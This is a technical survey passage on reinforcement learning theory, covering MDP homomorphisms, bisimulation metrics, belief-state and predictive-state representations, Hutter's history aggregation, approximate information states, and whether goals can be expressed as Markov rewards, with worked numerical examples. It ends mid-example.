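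Later papers extend homomorphisms to other settings. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) shows that they also preserve values in continuous MDPs, although lifting a policy to the original MDP then requires tools from functional analysis. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) proves a similar result for options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps.

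*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) applies the idea to agents that receive their feedback late. For example, if the corridor agent sees its position two steps late, its state must contain the last cell it saw and the two actions it has taken since, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 states. Every move is deterministic, so this information determines the current cell. A homomorphism therefore maps the 20 states to five, one for each current cell, and the fold reduces those five to three.

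A homomorphism requires each step in one process to match one step in the other. It can't merge cells 1 and 2 into a "left side", because one move to the right reaches the goal from cell 2 but not from cell 1. For hierarchical reinforcement learning, *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a more general relation that lets one abstract action correspond to several original steps. This relation includes every pair of MDPs related by a homomorphism or a bisimulation, as well as some pairs related by neither.

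### Measuring how nearly two states match

Small estimation errors can break exact equality of probabilities, and modellers usually estimate probabilities from data. Ferns and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state MDP. In a version of it, state v gives a reward of 1 and state u a reward of 0 at every step forever. State s moves to v with probability 0.50 and state t with probability 0.51, and otherwise both move to u. Bisimulation does not treat s and t as equivalent, although their probabilities of moving to v differ by only 0.01.

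Their remedy is a distance between states. Up to a scaling factor, it satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ],

where W is the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance. This is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into the other, if moving probability m from state x to state y costs m · d(x, y). Since d appears on both sides, one starts with d = 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until it settles.

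In the example, d(u, v) = 1 + 0.9 d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 10. Turning s's distribution into t's requires moving 0.01 of probability from u to v, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. Ferns and colleagues proved that two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Here the optimal values are 4.50 and 4.59, which differ by 0.09, the most the bound allows.

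The bound is far from exact in the corridor. Cells 2 and 4 have the same optimal value, but their distance is 1.81 because the formula compares "right" with "right" and "left" with "left". The lax bisimulation metric corrects this by comparing each action with the best match in the other state, which gives a distance of 0. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe both metrics as games. A challenger picks an action in one of the two states, and a matcher responds with an action in the other. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play moves to a new pair of states. The matcher has to repeat the challenger's action in the original metric but can choose any action in the lax one.

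A translation needs a distance between states of two MDPs. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the formula for the bisimulation metric within one MDP also works between two. This distance satisfies a triangle inequality, so the total error of successive translations is at most the sum of their errors. They also showed that if every state lies within σ of the state that represents it, the error in optimal value is at most σ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is half of an earlier bound.

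Knowing the distances doesn't tell us which small model is best, however. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) gave a polynomial-time test for whether two MDPs are equivalent, but proved that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard.

### Why long horizons make approximation weak

Suppose each abstract reward is within ε of the true reward in every state it stands for, and the transitions between classes agree exactly. Let Δ be the largest difference between the optimal value of a state and that of its abstract counterpart. In the Bellman equation, the immediate reward contributes at most ε to this difference and the future at most γΔ. Hence Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives

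Δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

For ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 when γ = 0.9 and 5 when γ = 0.99. The error in each room's value exactly equals the bound in both cases if one room gives a reward of 0.40 per step forever, another gives 0.50, and the abstract model merges them into one room that gives 0.45. But the bound is too loose if an error can occur only once. For example, if entering the corridor's goal from the right gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, and the folded model gives 0.95, no value is off by more than 0.05.

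An error of 5 out of 100 is the same share of what an agent can earn as an error of 0.5 out of 10, but the advantage of one action over another need not grow with the horizon. A single bonus of 2 is worth 2 under both discount factors. Value errors of at most 0.5 can't make an action without the bonus look better than an otherwise equal action with it, but errors of 5 can.

As the horizon lengthens, errors in transitions grow even as a share of total value. For example, a machine yields a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently after each step, and an abstract model of it omits the breakdowns. With γ = 0.9, the machine's value is 9.17, but 10 in the model. With γ = 0.99, its value is 50.25, but 100 in the model. Tao and colleagues' bound on the error is 0.9 in the first case and 99 in the second, so it excludes almost nothing at the longer horizon.

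Their bound for transferring a policy is looser still, at 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the MDPs. At γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.5 allows a loss of 10, which is the largest possible loss if rewards lie between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are wrong, the general argument about value errors limits the loss to twice the distance, or 1. The looser bound held in their tests on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, where an earlier measure of similarity failed to bound the loss.

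Ferns and colleagues saw the same pattern on a five-by-five grid. Their bounds became looser as they raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9, although the shape of the bound followed the true error well. Higher discount factors also require more computation. Computing their scaled metric to within 0.01 takes about 44 applications of the formula at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. They also tried a metric that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discount factors it switched abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything.

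Zurek and colleagues construct an MDP in which every state can reach every other, yet without discounting, any two distinct states are infinitely far apart even under the lax metric. The states form a ring, and an agent can only stay put or move counterclockwise. Whenever the matcher is about to bring the two positions together, the challenger switches to controlling the other position, so they never meet.

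The directed metric restricts the challenger to one of the two positions. It is finite for this kind of MDP if every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged, but it bounds differences in value in only one direction. The original metric also stays finite if the same action, taken in any two states, leads to overlapping distributions over next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an overlap of at least 0.2, no distance exceeds 5, however long the horizon. A long horizon is therefore harmless when two states soon lead to the same future, but the overlap doesn't help a model whose rewards are wrong at every step.

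*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) reduces computing the discounted bisimulation metric to solving a robust MDP, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set.

### What coarser abstractions keep

An engineer who only wants good decisions may not need the simpler process to match the detailed one's rewards and transitions. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) arranged state abstractions in a hierarchy by what merged states must have in common. All of these abstractions keep the action labels fixed. Each condition in the table implies the one below it.

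| Abstraction | Merged states share |
|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and transition probabilities to every class |
| Q^π-irrelevance | The value of each action under every policy that treats merged states alike |
| Q\*-irrelevance | The value of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards |
| a\*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value |
| π\*-irrelevance | An optimal action |

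In the corridor, only π\*-irrelevance merges any cells. It merges cells 1 and 2, where "right" is optimal, and cells 4 and 5, where "left" is optimal. The goal can join either pair. This abstraction preserves which side of the goal the agent is on but not its distance from the goal, the reverse of what the homomorphism does.

Coarser abstractions depend more on the particular problem. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 1.11 one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both have a value of about 1, so Q\*-irrelevance allows merging them. With γ = 0.5, their values are 1 and 0.56, so it does not. Bisimulation never merges these two states because their immediate rewards differ, and the states it does merge stay equivalent under any discount factor. This matters when reusing an abstraction in a new problem, which is the subject of *Transferring State Abstractions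 Between MDPs*.

An abstraction can also lead a learner away from the optimal policy even when it can express that policy. For example, a prospector starts half of all days at a rich pit, where digging pays 9, and the other half at a camp. At the camp, the prospector can sell supplies for 3 or walk to a poor pit, where digging pays 1 on the next step. Resting at either pit pays nothing, and the day ends after a sale, a dig or a rest.

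Digging is optimal at both pits, so π\*-irrelevance merges them into one state, "pit". The optimal policy is to sell at the camp and dig at the pit. But a learner that uses the merged state estimates the value of digging from a mixture of rich and poor pits. Even if it always leaves the camp, it does half its digging at the rich pit, so its estimate is at least 5. With γ = 0.9, walking then appears to be worth at least 4.5, which is more than the 3 from selling, but it is actually worth 0.9. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the merged state doesn't record which pit the learner visited.

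The a\*-irrelevance condition rules out this merger because the pits have different optimal values, 1 and 9. When the condition holds, the merged state has the right optimal value, so it doesn't cause errors in the estimates for earlier states. Estimates for inferior actions may still depend on how often the learner visits each of the merged states, but they remain below the value of the optimal action.

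### Translating an MDP into an easier class

A translation can also make an MDP easier to solve without removing any states. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, defined a class of problems in which the agent has no list of actions. In state x it chooses the probabilities u(x′ | x) of the next states directly, at a cost of

q(x) + KL(u(· | x) ‖ p(· | x)).

The first term is the cost of being in x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen probabilities from the passive dynamics p, which describe what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent can't give positive probability to a transition that is impossible under p. For example, if p is a fair coin and heads costs 1, the best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 0.27, because avoiding heads altogether would increase the divergence by more than it would reduce the expected cost of heads.

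Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x until the agent reaches a goal state, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). The Bellman equation then becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′).

This equation is linear in z, and solving it requires no search over actions. Once z is known, the optimal u(x′ | x) is proportional to p(x′ | x) z(x′).

To embed an ordinary MDP, Todorov chooses the state cost q and the passive dynamics p so that each original action, treated as a distribution over next states, keeps its original cost. The target model also allows distributions that the original lacks. Suppose one action leads left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, another does the reverse, and each costs 0.5. The embedding makes p an even split and q about 0.13. An agent in the target model can therefore choose even odds at a cost of about 0.13, while in the original it would have to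 pick one of the two actions by a coin toss, at a cost of 0.5.

The optimal cost in the target is thus never higher than in the original, but the original may have no policy that achieves it. The lifting proof doesn't apply, for the same reason it failed for the "jump" in the corridor. Todorov instead replaces each optimal choice in the target with the original action that has the closest transition probabilities.

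Todorov tested the embedding on a machine repair problem with 100 levels of wear, ten levels of repair effort and 50 time steps. The embedded costs accounted for 99.3% of the variance in the true optimal costs. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. Todorov had no theoretical error bound, so this result is weak evidence of how the embedding would do on a different problem.

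A related construction finds shortest paths by giving every state except the goal a large penalty. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, it ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding its results down gave the exact length of every shortest path.

The equation stays linear for finite-horizon, total and average cost, but not for discounted cost. The class also requires that the agent's controls and the random noise can cause the same transitions, so it can't represent a gust of wind that pushes a car sideways if the driver controls only the throttle.

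## Can an agent that uses its whole history be rewritten as one with a state?

Any environment becomes an MDP if we treat each complete history as a state. This translation is exact, because the history contains everything the agent could use to predict what comes next. But no history repeats, so the agent can't learn by revisiting a state. A more useful translation merges histories while keeping whatever matters for choosing actions.

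### From hidden states to beliefs

In a POMDP, the agent can replace its history with its belief state b. Write b(s) for the probability of hidden state s under this belief, and O(o | s′, a) for the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over s. The denominator is the total probability of observing o, which makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

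The belief b is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once we know it, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the future. This follows from the update, because the probability of the next observation depends on the history only through b, and the next belief can be computed from b, a and o alone. Repeating the argument shows that b determines the probability of every future sequence of observations under any plan of action.

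We can therefore define an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its actions are those of the POMDP, its reward is ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), and its probability of moving from b to b′ is the total probability of the observations that produce b′. The function from histories to beliefs is a homomorphism that leaves actions unchanged, so the lifting proof for MDPs applies here. The optimal values are the same, and an optimal policy of the belief MDP is optimal in the POMDP. Some history-based policies have no counterpart among policies that depend only on the current belief, such as one that takes a different action on every third step regardless of the belief.

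Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, note that this reward function may seem strange, because the agent appears to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model makes b(s) the true probability of s, so ρ is the true expected reward. The translation is therefore only as good as the model behind the update. (Objectives that really do depend on beliefs are a different matter, which arises with active inference.)

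### Listening for a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the translation with an agent in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again.

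Suppose the agent starts with even odds and hears the tiger on the left twice. Its belief that the tiger is on the left is then

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 histories but only 11 beliefs.

| Left sounds minus right sounds | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
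|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 9.4 |

With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, it should always listen first, because opening a door would move the tiger, and the agent wouldn't know where it was for its last action. In the discounted problem without a time limit, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other.

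An agent can carry out this policy with five memory states, one for each difference from −2 to 2, and no probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues extract such a controller automatically from the solution of the belief MDP. The controller acts like the belief-based agent after every history that can occur when the agent follows the policy. A difference of three never occurs in those histories, so the controller has no state for it.

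The size of the controller depends on the accuracy of the sensor. If listening is right only 65% of the time, one side has to be ahead by five before the agent opens a door, which takes 11 memory states. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general bound on how large the best controller can be for a problem of a given size. An agent that wrongly assumes 85% accuracy would open a door after a lead of two, expecting a reward of 6.7. If the true accuracy is 65%, the agent has only a 78% chance of being right, and its expected reward is −14.7.

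### What the belief MDP costs

The tiger problem has two hidden states, but a belief about them can be any number between 0 and 1. With n hidden states, a belief is described by n − 1 such numbers. The translation turns a finite state space into a continuous one, so the usual methods for finite MDPs no longer apply directly.

For a fixed number of steps, a plan can be written as a tree that specifies an action for each sequence of observations. Each tree's expected reward is a linear function of the belief. The optimal value function is the maximum over all trees, so it is convex and consists of finitely many linear pieces. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 possible two-step trees are needed to cover all beliefs. Without a time limit, the optimal value function may have infinitely many pieces, but the one for a long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as we like.

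The number of trees grows quickly, to over 14 million for four steps of the tiger problem. Algorithms can discard most of them, but planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is still hard in the worst case. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Planning in a finite MDP takes only polynomial time. Turning a POMDP into an MDP preserves the optimal policy but doesn't make it easier to find.

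### Replacing hidden states with predictions

A belief refers to hidden states. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed the predictive state representation (PSR), which instead describes the agent's situation by predictions about observable events. Each prediction is about a test, which is a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction is the probability that these observations occur if the agent takes these actions.

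*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives PSRs from an infinite matrix with a row for every history h and a column for every test t. Each entry is the probability p(t | h) that the test succeeds after that history. If the matrix has rank k, we can compute all its columns from k of them by fixed linear formulas. The tests for these k columns are the core tests, and their k predictions serve as the state.

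In the tiger problem, two core tests are enough: "listen and hear left" and "listen and hear right". Let x and y be their predictions. The probability of hearing left twice in a row is then

0.8725x − 0.1275y.

At even odds, x and y are both 0.5, so this probability is 0.3725. Dividing by x gives 0.745, the new prediction after the agent hears left once. The belief MDP gives the same answer, since a belief of 0.85 implies a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745 of hearing left again.

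Any POMDP with k hidden states has a PSR with at most k core tests. Each row of the matrix is a belief multiplied by a table of test probabilities, with one row for each hidden state. The table has only k rows, so the matrix's rank can't exceed k. The PSR preserves every prediction about observations, but it can lose the reward. For example, the reward might depend on a valve that has no effect on the matrix because no sensor reports its position. The modeller then has to add the reward to what the tests predict.

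A matrix of finite rank can have infinitely many distinct rows. Two numbers are enough to compute the tiger agent's predictions, however long its history. But each further sound from the left changes those predictions, so no agent that remembers only the last n steps can always predict correctly.

The state can be even smaller if the formulas can be nonlinear. Singh and colleagues cite a register of k bits that the agent can rotate in either direction, though it can see and flip only the leftmost bit. A POMDP needs 2ᵏ states to model this register, and a linear PSR needs predictions for 2ᵏ tests, but a nonlinear PSR needs predictions for only k + 1. With 20 bits, the nonlinear PSR needs 21 predictions, while the linear one needs over a million.

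### A process with no finite hidden-state model

Not every PSR can be translated back into a finite POMDP. The standard example is Jaeger's probability clock, which has dimension 3 but no exact model with finitely many hidden states. It has no actions, so we can think of it as an environment that the agent only watches. Singh and colleagues attribute the greater generality of PSRs to the fact that their weights can be negative, as one is in the formula for the tiger's PSR, while a POMDP's transition and observation probabilities can't be.

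Jaeger (2012), in *An improved probability clock*, describes a state vector in three-dimensional space and two symbols. Symbol a rotates the vector around an axis by a fixed angle, and symbol b returns it to its starting position. In a version with simple numbers, the probability of seeing at least t consecutive a's after a reset is

g(t) = 0.5ᵗ (1 + 0.3 cos t) / 1.3,

with the angle in radians. The chance that the next symbol is another a is g(t + 1)/g(t). Starting from t = 0, this gives 0.45, 0.38, 0.40, 0.57, 0.67, 0.59, 0.48 and so on. The chance keeps rising and falling, but it never settles into a repeating pattern, because a full turn is 2π steps and π is irrational.

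A hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions, can't produce the clock's oscillation with finitely many states. During a long run of a's, the model repeatedly multiplies its vector of state probabilities by the same matrix of nonnegative numbers. The theory of such matrices implies that an oscillation dies out relative to the rest unless its period is a whole number of steps. The clock's oscillation doesn't die out, even though its period isn't a whole number of steps.

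An infinite hidden-state model is easy to build, with the number of a's since the last b as the state. A finite model can also approximate the clock very well. A counter that stops at 20 is exact until a run of 20 a's, which happens less than once in a million resets. The clock has no exact translation into a finite POMDP, but that doesn't mean an agent would lose much by using an approximate one.

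Jaeger's observable operator models have the same power as linear PSRs when there are no actions. According to Jaeger, hidden Markov models cover only some of the processes that observable operator models can describe. With actions, the version whose states Jaeger interprets as predictions is no longer equivalent to linear PSRs, because all of its tests must use the same sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues give a four-state POMDP in which one action reveals whether the state is s₁ and another reveals whether it is s₂. No single sequence of actions distinguishes everything the agent may need to know, so Jaeger's version can't represent this POMDP, although a PSR can.

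Negative weights also mean that a model learned from data may predict negative "probabilities" for some events, as Zhao and Jaeger (2009) explain in *Norm Observable Operator Models*. No algorithm can determine, for every model, whether it will ever do so. A hidden Markov model avoids the problem because all of its parameters are probabilities.

### Merging histories by the value of actions

Beliefs and PSRs preserve predictions about everything the agent might observe. An agent that only needs to act well can merge many more histories into the same state. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) considers a function φ that maps each history to one of finitely many states. The environment can be any process that produces observations and rewards, including the computable environments of AIXI. The merged process need not be Markov, so the next state may depend on parts of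 the history that φ discards.

Let Q\*(h, a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Hutter's theorem assumes finitely many actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1. It also requires that if φ maps two histories to the same state, their Q\* values differ by at most ε for every action. This condition extends Q\*-irrelevance from MDP states to arbitrary histories and allows for error.

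To plan with the merged states, Hutter builds a surrogate MDP. Its transition and reward probabilities for a state s and action a are a weighted average over the histories that φ maps to s, and any weights will do. The optimal policy of the surrogate, applied to the original environment through φ, loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof resembles the argument for approximate MDPs:

1. Let δ be the largest difference between Q\*(h, a) and the surrogate's value for the corresponding state and action.
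2. The surrogate's value for s and a differs from the average of Q\* over the merged histories by at most γδ, because only the values of future states can be wrong.
3. That average differs from each individual Q\*(h, a) by at most ε. Adding the two errors gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ), as before.
4. The action that looks best in the surrogate is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best one, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Making such a mistake at every step costs at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

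Hutter gives an example in which the merged process is far from Markov. The original process has four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and φ keeps only the last digit, so it merges 00 with 10. After 10, the reward is 0 and the next digit kept is always 1. After 00, the reward is 0.24 and the next digit kept is 1 only half the time. Bisimulation would not merge the two, but with γ = 0.9 both have a value of 4.74. A surrogate that weights them equally has a reward of 0.12 and a 75% chance of moving to 1, and it also gives the merged state a value of 4.74.

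Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theorem to functions that also relabel actions, as the folded corridor did. The bound doubles to 4ε/(1 − γ)². Their example is a grid roughly symmetric about its diagonal. In one cell they swap the effects of "up" and "down", then adjust the two rewards so that Q\* stays the same. An MDP homomorphism can no longer merge that cell with its mirror image, but the extended theorem still allows the merger.

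### How few states are enough?

Hutter uses the theorem to show that every environment has a small surrogate. If φ rounds the vector of Q\* values to a grid, histories in the same grid cell satisfy the condition automatically. For a loss of at most ε′, the number of states is no more than

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the bound is nine million states. It doesn't depend on the number of observations or on how the environment works. But it grows exponentially with the number of actions, and at γ = 0.99 the same relative loss would require up to 90 billion states.

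Hutter points out that constructing this φ requires Q\*, and anyone who knows Q\* already knows how to act. The result matters for learning if the agent has a set of candidate functions that includes a suitable one, because it could then look for a function that represents Q\* well without requiring the merged process to be Markov. Hutter shows that frequency counts can estimate the surrogate under fairly weak conditions, and suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work outside them. He only sketches how to learn φ.

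A second difficulty is memory. An agent needs to compute φ of its current history, and the previous merged state may not be enough for this. Suppose φ puts beliefs of 0.97 and 0.99 about the tiger in the same class. One sound from the other side lowers the first to 0.85 and the second to 0.97, which may belong to different classes. If they do, the agent must keep its exact belief or its whole history to work out its class. The encoder may therefore need unlimited memory, even though the policy has finitely many inputs.

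As with the prospector's two pits, a shared optimal action isn't enough to justify merging two states. In one of Hutter's counterexamples, γ = 0 and the same action is optimal in both states. Its reward is 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, while the other action's rewards are 0 and 1/2. The better action always leads to the first state, and the worse one leads to each state half the time. If we merge the states and average each action's rewards over the states it leads to in the long run, the worse action appears better, with a reward of 1/4 compared with 1/6.

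Hutter left open whether it is enough for merged histories to share an optimal action and have nearly the same optimal value. If it were, the number of states would grow only linearly with the number of actions. The answer appears to be no. Majeed and Hutter cite a theorem from the 2016 journal version of Hutter's paper, which shows that a policy obtained by merging histories of nearly equal value can be arbitrarily bad in the original environment. The surrogate does recover the optimal policy when the values match exactly and the optimal actions agree.

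### Approximate information states

Conditions on Q\* are hard to check because they depend on optimal behaviour in the distant future. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning in partially observed systems* (Subramanian et al., 2022) uses conditions on the next step instead. A function σ compresses the history h into a state z = σ(h), and a model predicts rewards and transitions from z. For every history and action, the model's expected reward must be within ε of the true one, and its distribution over the next compressed state must be within δ of the true one.

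Several measures of distance between distributions are possible. If we take half the sum of the absolute differences, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value in the model exceeds 1/(1 − γ). An error of δ in the probabilities then changes the expected value of the next state by at most δ/(1 − γ). The argument used for approximate MDPs gives a largest value error of

α = (ε + γδ/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

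The policy that is optimal in the model loses at most 2α. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.38 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 21.8 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. When δ = 0, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the bound in Hutter's theorem. The extra factor is absent because this model predicts the consequences of every policy on the compressed states, so its errors don't accumulate a second time when the agent follows the model's optimal policy.

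The conditions also suggest how to learn σ. An agent can train a neural network to predict the next reward and the next compressed state, and measure the network's errors on data. If the network computes each compressed state from the previous one and the latest action and observation, the agent no longer needs to store its history. But the bound requires small errors after every history, including histories that are rare or absent in the data.

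Later papers cited in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) use approximate information states to analyse the convergence of Q-learning with recurrent networks. They also use them in actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with an estimate of its value. Another line of work doesn't use probabilities. In *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), the compressed state must predict the set of possible costs and next states. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the predicted and true sets, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the resulting strategy has a bounded loss. However, it calls its learning example a toy problem and leaves open how to construct good compressions other than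 by rounding the state.

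## Can every goal be written as a reward?

The translations so far changed the states of a problem but kept its reward. But many goals don't start out as rewards. A delivery firm may want to earn as much as possible without causing too much damage, and someone has to turn this goal into a reward before a reinforcement learner can pursue it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that this is always possible, since it holds that everything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

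### The axioms behind the hypothesis

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals satisfy the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its distribution over histories is always at least as good. The reward r(t) must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition t, which is an observation and an action. The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may also depend on the transition.

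They prove that a suitable r and γ exist exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. In the table, A, B and C are distributions over histories.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
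| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same transition t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t) |

Completeness rules out goals that leave two options incomparable, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this axiom in 1962. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, and Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal could have them.

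The delivery firm's goal violates independence if the firm limits its expected damage to 1. The firm then prefers a route that earns 5 and causes no damage to one that earns 10 but causes damage of 2, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van takes its route or stays in the garage. The first route now earns 2.5 on average. The second earns 5 on average with an expected damage of 1, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers the second route.

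Continuity fails if the firm puts safety strictly before income. It prefers a safe route that earns 10 to a safe route that earns 5, and prefers either to a crash. But it ranks any gamble that risks a crash below the safe 5, so no gamble between the 10 and the crash is exactly as good as the 5. Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow utilities with several dimensions.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks all distributions. Writing t·A for A with t in front, the fifth axiom then becomes

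u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B)).

If B is the empty history, which has utility 0, this gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The utility of a single transition can therefore serve as its reward, and applying the formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. An earlier axiom, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, requires only that adding the same first transition to two histories never reverses the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, this earlier axiom is equivalent to theirs with γ(t) allowed to exceed 1.

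Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This reply assumes that the goal behind the behaviour satisfies the axioms, which a critic would dispute.

### A goal that needs memory

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a robot directs traffic at one junction and then at a second, where its shift ends. At each junction it sends the cars to the left or the right side of the road. The designer wants it to pick the same side at both, but doesn't mind which. If the robot sees only which junction it is at, it has four deterministic policies, of which only left–left and right–right are acceptable.

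No Markov reward makes exactly the two acceptable policies optimal:

1. Suppose left–left is optimal. Since the robot visits both junctions, "left" must attain the maximum in the Bellman equation at each of them.
2. Suppose right–right is also optimal. Then "right" must attain the maximum at each junction too.
3. Both actions are therefore optimal at both junctions, so left–right and right–left are optimal as well.

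Allowing small differences in value doesn't help. Each policy's value is the sum of a term for the first junction and a term for the second, so the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have a higher value than both unacceptable ones.

The designer prefers "left" at the second junction if the robot chose "left" at the first, and "right" if it chose "right". Under the fifth axiom, a shared first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it, so no single reward fits both cases.

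Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this example, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of fixed length. For each, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies, one for each direction.

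*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for acceptable sets too strongly, as if every finite environment had one that no reward can express. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for all others expresses any acceptable set.

Whether a reward exists can also depend on whether the acceptable policies must all be equally good. Suppose the traffic designer rejects only right–right. A reward of 1 for each "left" puts right–right below the other three policies. But no reward makes those three equally good and right–right worse, because if left–right and right–left are both optimal, right–right is optimal too.

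A reward also cannot express a goal that specifies what to do in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so they earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by definition, since they compare policies only by their histories.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a given finite environment. A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, with each state's reward weighted by how often the policy is expected to visit that state and later visits discounted. The requirement that good policies have higher values than bad ones is then a set of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only finitely many values.

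They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So these failures aren't limited to contrived cases, though random sets may not resemble the goals people have.

### Several objectives, risk and ability

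Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies. They do so because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, and because matching one policy is too easy, since any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward.

They first consider goals that combine several rewards. Suppose a clinic van serves two villages. It can stay in the east or the west and treat 10 patients there, drive back and forth and treat 4 in each, or stay parked. The health service wants to maximise the smaller of the two villages' expected totals, so it ranks driving back and forth first, with a smaller total of 4.

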